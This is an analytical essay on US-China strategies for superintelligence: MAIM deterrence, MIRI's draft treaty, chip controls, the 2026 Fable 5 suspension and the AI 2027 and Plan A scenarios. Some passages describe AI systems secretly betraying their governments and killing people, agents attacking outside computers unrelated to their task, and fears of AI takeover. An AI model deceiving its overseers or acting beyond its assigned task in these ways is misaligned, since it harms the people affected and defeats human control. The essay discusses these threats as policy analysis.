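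The trigger is a bid for dominance, above all what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human researchers involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. Rivals would have reason to stop it whether or not they expected its owner to keep control, since an AI system that escaped would threaten them too. They could escalate in steps:

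1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Several measures are meant to keep this standoff from turning into a war. Governments would explain the steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots, and AI systems might one day do the inspecting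 without revealing company secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but hope it will give governments a reason to accept verification.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a nonproliferation program with a different target from Aschenbrenner's. It aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, but leaves the other superpower with its own advanced AI. Governments would track every high-end chip, and chips could report their location and shut down if someone moved them across the wrong border. Companies would protect model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping out the best state spies is implausible, partly because American companies depend on Chinese researchers. They also want an international ban on releasing the weights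 of any model as capable as an expert virologist. China could agree to all of this out of self-interest, without first accepting defeat, as Moscow did with nuclear nonproliferation.

### What the saboteurs would need to know

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how far the other has progressed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side can know this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than the leading American ones. A government might miss a more important advance and lose everything, or mistake a national cloud-computing program for a superintelligence project and start a war. Spying is also a provocation, because information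 about a rival's progress may help the spy's own country catch up.

When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, but some American officials still would not believe that a bomb had been tested. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls this episode and argues that nothing similar is likely to reveal when a rival's AI crosses the threshold.

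Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They wrote that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right about that, but a government that has prepared its attacks and announced when it will use them may be more ready to act on bad information.

Critics also said that MAIM lacks red lines, meaning clear thresholds that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is one. David Abecassis had objected that superintelligence might follow such research within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating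 cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. The comparison is loose, though, because everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas companies hand research over to AI gradually and mostly in private.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic objection. A country would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still make a determined country spend money on protection and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. They add that if the country pressed on anyway, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps", which might mean war. Sabotage also has a mixed record. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran built more.

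*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to MAIM, proposing to make the AI industry resilient so that attacking it is less tempting. Resilience lowers q in the earlier example, whereas MAIM depends on keeping q high for both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a heavily fortified data centre would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Both strategies would leave China with its own AI industry, and neither requires either side to win the race.

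### Agreeing to stop

Katzke and Futerman think the two sides could agree not to build superintelligence at all. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

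Much depends on the 2, because a government confident of controlling its own superintelligence might value winning alone at more than 10, and would then race even if it were sure that its rival would not. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* predicts that governments will think this way, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gains supremacy. Katzke and Futerman's model is therefore most hopeful if leaders come to believe that they would probably lose control. In their own example, a government would race anyway if it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control and a 20 per cent chance that China would build superintelligence if the government held back.

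Inspection is the other difficulty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose research Katzke and Futerman rely on, found that arms control works best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not integrated into the economy. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they conclude that AI meets neither condition. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out anyway, because it would need the largest data centres. But companies also use their largest data centres to train models for the public, so inspectors would have to check both where the chips were and what they were doing.

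The campaign group ControlAI had proposed a halt in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It wanted governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, set up international institutions to keep AI under control, and only then develop very powerful AI that people could understand and direct.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a council that other powerful states could join. The main limits apply to the total number of calculations used to train a model:

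- Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² calculations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train a model at all.

The treaty's limit on training would be low enough to forbid another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, although people could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would at first have constant physical access to them.

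The draft also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues say they regret. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² calculations what takes 10²⁴ today, and the draft's limits on computation would restrict very little. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

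This coalition could start enforcing its rule without first winning the AI race, and the rule would bind its own members. American and Chinese companies, which are closest to superintelligence, would give up the most. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with dangers such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. The proposal acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead, that everyone would go without some useful AI, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. It also acknowledges that no government yet has the will to sign.

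### Countries that stay out, and members that cheat

One objection is that someone else would build superintelligence while the members waited. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country might take a couple of years. In a later post, MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries didn't join, because its members would control the supply of chips. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Countries outside the agreement would be left with chips that wore out and became obsolete.

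Members would get access to shared computing power for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs of monitoring. Outsiders would face trade restrictions and bans on their AI services. If any country, member or not, made credible moves towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with sanctions and could go on to cyberattacks and to seizing or disabling that country's hardware. MIRI cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as a precedent. This would still coerce people who never agreed to the rule, but the coalition would have a better justification than Aschenbrenner's, because its own members would also have given up building superintelligence.

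Aschenbrenner objects to early treaties because a country could break out and build superintelligence first. His objection applies to this draft because it leaves existing chips intact. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the chip factories would be safer, since a country that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong inspections and the will to enforce the rules would stop a rogue state in time.

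That answer is convincing for a small country that has few chips and depends on trade, but much less so for the United States or China, which would still have enormous numbers of chips on their own soil. The draft requires a country that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters, but a superpower could refuse. Its rival's main recourse would then be to attack the data centres, so a treaty between the two would depend in part on the same threat of sabotage as MAIM.

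## 2026: the US lead, the coalition and the talks with China

Aschenbrenner hoped the coalition would lead by about two years, enough to stop for six months at the most dangerous point. By the newest measure, the American lead in December 2026 was about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the first publicly available closed model that had scored as well, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude had reached that level 93 days before the measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model came out.

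Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, by the US government's testing centre, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the lead of six to 12 months that had reassured American officials might have disappeared. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent, but a percentage is hard to convert into time. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 8 per cent below the best American model.

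None of these figures is close to two years. If a coalition with a three-month lead paused for six months and China kept going, the coalition would finish the pause three months behind. With the seven-month lead that Epoch AI gives as the average, it would finish one month ahead.

The true lead could be longer, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. A three-month lead may also mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If this continues, a follower three months behind could be far less capable, as Bostrom predicted for a fast takeoff. But nobody has shown that China is falling behind in this way, and Kimi's scores are some evidence that it is not.

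Kimi is also a problem for nonproliferation because anyone can download it. Aschenbrenner expected open models to stay a couple of years behind the best models, but according to Epoch AI, the average lag in 2026 has been four months. A US-led coalition can tell American companies to keep their weights private, but it has no such power over Moonshot, and nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

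### Chip policy changes direction

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Two years later private companies still build the leading American models. The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025, was also compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to science. Aschenbrenner expected a government project by 2027 or 2028, which could still happen.

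Washington has done more to control chips, though not consistently. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries could buy none. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It came closer than any other US policy to Aschenbrenner's inner and outer circles. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, partly because it would have offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Any coalition that keeps superintelligence for its members would cause the same offence on a larger scale.

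In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 was more powerful than any chip Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. Five months later the two countries were at an impasse over these sales, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The US then tightened its policy again. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls as part of the annual defence bill.

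The controls do seem to hurt Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. That would triple Raschka's gap but still leave China in the race. A nonproliferation regime would also have to hold for decades, and in under two years Washington wrote a worldwide licensing system, scrapped it, offered China better chips and then restricted the renting of chips abroad. A government deciding whether to close its own AI projects in exchange for American supply would have good reason to ask whether US policy would stay the same.

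### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

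The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials apparently believed someone had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic examined the technique and found that it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that view, but the government published no evidence against it.

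On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited number of users, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

Europeans noticed that being US allies had not helped them. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) said that Washington had in effect used the "kill switch" that some Europeans had been warning about. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) described how politicians who agree on little else, from Gabriel Attal in France to Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined the calls for European AI. *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) treated the episode as a step towards normalizing such cutoffs.

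The shutdown was short, and there is no sign that Washington meant to pressure its allies. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. Countries that had closed their own projects under Aschenbrenner's deal would be more exposed. In June, a single letter cut off the whole world within hours, even though nobody had broken an agreement. To protect itself against this, an ally would need a copy of the weights on its own soil or a vote on any suspension. The coalition might reasonably refuse to provide a copy, because it could be stolen.

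Customers who can't rely on American models can also turn to Chinese ones. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and that American export controls cannot restrict them. So each cutoff makes Chinese models a little more attractive relative to American ones.

### An accord without allies

The United States and its allies still have no joint project to build superintelligence, and no program that gives other countries its benefits in exchange for restraint. Two existing schemes cover part of this. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, brings together countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and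 software abroad. Neither requires participants to give up building their own advanced AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary safety commitments and is less like Aschenbrenner's proposal than its name suggests. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027.

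These measures could help a future coalition, because a government that wants to enforce rules abroad will need to know what its own companies are doing. But the accord is between the US government and American industry. It creates no body in which allies have a vote, and it makes no offer to China. It also doesn't settle how fast the companies may develop AI. Two months after the signing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called for legislation to impose speed limits.

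### What Beijing has said

China's government has publicly rejected the principle behind Aschenbrenner's deal. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes technological monopolies, as well as exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible home. These positions suit a country that is behind, and China might drop them if it took the lead.

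China may not be in the race that Aschenbrenner describes. Kyle Chan, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and schools, rather than pursue artificial general intelligence. China's armed forces also want to use AI. If Chan is right, China might give up superintelligence more readily than hawks expect. It would be much less willing to accept limits on ordinary AI, and Aschenbrenner's limits on dual-use applications could easily cover it.

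Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and several colleagues met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That would rule out an uncontrolled intelligence explosion in any country, including the United States. Yao and his colleagues do not speak for the Communist Party, but their position shows that a limit on every country has respected supporters in China.

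The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings. China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. When CSIS published its analysis of the meeting, the US had not issued a matching statement and China had not given a date for the dialogue. Xi made a state visit to the United States in September, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

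The US and China can both support nonproliferation that keeps AI from terrorists and criminals, as Washington and Moscow both supported nuclear nonproliferation. A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a crisis. But these steps do not limit what either country may build.

### Would China accept second place, or keep its word?

Any deal that did limit them would have to address which country is ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will reject any agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and to use the threat to get a deal that binds both sides. Chip controls are the obvious way to throttle it.

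Aschenbrenner also relies on American leverage, but he would use it to make China accept that it had lost, while Salib and Goldstein would use it to get a mutual agreement. Export controls can help secure such an agreement only if Washington is willing to relax them once China agrees. If Washington intends to keep them regardless, China gains little by signing and has more reason to spend its money on making its own chips. China also has to believe the threat of controls, and the H200 decision probably made that threat less credible.

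American hawks doubt that China would keep any such agreement. Xi promised Barack Obama in September 2015 that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking, but in 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the promise allowed. Hotlines have also disappointed. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

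This is a good argument against trusting China's word, and Chinese officials could make a similar one about the United States, which left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The argument is weaker against an agreement that inspectors can check. It also counts against Aschenbrenner's own deal, because if China cheats on treaties, it would presumably cheat on that one too. He would answer that an overwhelmingly strong coalition could catch and punish cheating, but that depends on a lead the United States so far does not have.

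The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. As in Katzke and Futerman's model, this conclusion depends on how leaders value winning alone. A close race should make restraint look better to both sides, since neither can be confident of winning.

### From AI 2027 to Plan A

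Some of the people who described the AI race most vividly now want to stop it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. Both include a settlement between the United States and China.

In the first, the two countries race, and each builds a superintelligent system it does not control. The systems negotiate a peace treaty and jointly design a successor supposed to enforce it. People celebrate, but the successor serves the machines' goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the second, the leading American company slows down long enough to build a system that obeys its overseers, and still finishes first. China's system is not loyal to Beijing, and it secretly betrays the Chinese government in exchange for resources in space. The public treaty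 promises peace and shared prosperity. A few years later, a bloodless coup aided by drones brings down the Communist Party, and the United States dominates a new world government.

In the second ending, the Americans win, then make a deal and share the wealth, much as Aschenbrenner proposed. The treaty does not protect the Chinese government, and a small American committee holds most of the power. Kokotajlo's team did not recommend this outcome, and a story cannot prove it would happen. Still, a Chinese official who read it would find little reason to believe a promise of noninterference.

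The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction", in the words of the AI Futures Project. The United States and China agree to ban rapid intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview that Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, explains how the deal would work:

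- Companies would publish how they train their most advanced models, though customers' conversations would stay private.
- Several companies in several countries would be allowed to catch up with the leaders.
- Each government would regulate its own companies, and every member could check what the others were doing.
- If the deal collapsed, members would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it.

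The last provision is meant to address the growth of computing power during the agreement, which would make a race that restarted in 2035 much faster than one today. Each country might hold a kill switch for its rival's new data centres. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. Kokotajlo thinks inspection is feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres, and inspection equipment would add no more than about 1 per cent to the cost of each new one.

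Aschenbrenner wants one coalition to get far ahead and then stop the others, whereas Kokotajlo supports Plan A, in which the others catch up so that nobody has a monopoly. Plan A would still need enforcement against countries that tried to race, and both superpowers would have to accept being vulnerable to each other. Its supporters give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

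One reader on the forum LessWrong argued that if researchers keep publishing under Plan A, somebody may discover a way to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and inspectors watching large data centres would miss it. The reply was that Plan A does try to slow such discoveries. Another reader pointed out that secrecy has its own problem, because if only Washington and Beijing knew the method, either could run it without telling the other. Like MIRI's draft treaty, Plan A works best if progress keeps requiring enormous numbers of chips.

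Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. According to 80,000 Hours, his reason is that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, and Aschenbrenner's two-year cushion would matter less. Kimi's short lag is consistent with this explanation, but also with China soon being able to move ahead on its own.

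### Amodei slows down but wants to stay ahead

Amodei, who had hoped in 2024 for a permanent democratic lead, published two essays in 2026 that argue for slower AI development. In September he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

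He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

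In November Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His company, Anthropic, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which shows how little one company can achieve by slowing down alone.

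So Amodei has changed his mind about speed more than about who should lead. His plan is safer than a flat-out race, and limits on American companies alone would not need Beijing's consent. But if the lead is three months, those companies cannot slow down by a year or two and stay ahead unless China slows down too. Salib predicts that China will refuse while the United States insists on keeping both the lead and the chip controls. Amodei would have to give up part of the lead or some of the controls, or hope that Kokotajlo is right and Chinese companies slow down when American ones do.

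### What Americans want

Americans seem to want both to lead in AI and to develop it cautiously. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological strength, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Given two options, 80 per cent chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent chose to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

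The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads and which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute's position may have influenced how it worded the question, although Gallup's result points the same way. In these questions, neither organisation told people to assume that China would carry on, or asked whether they would support using force to stop it.
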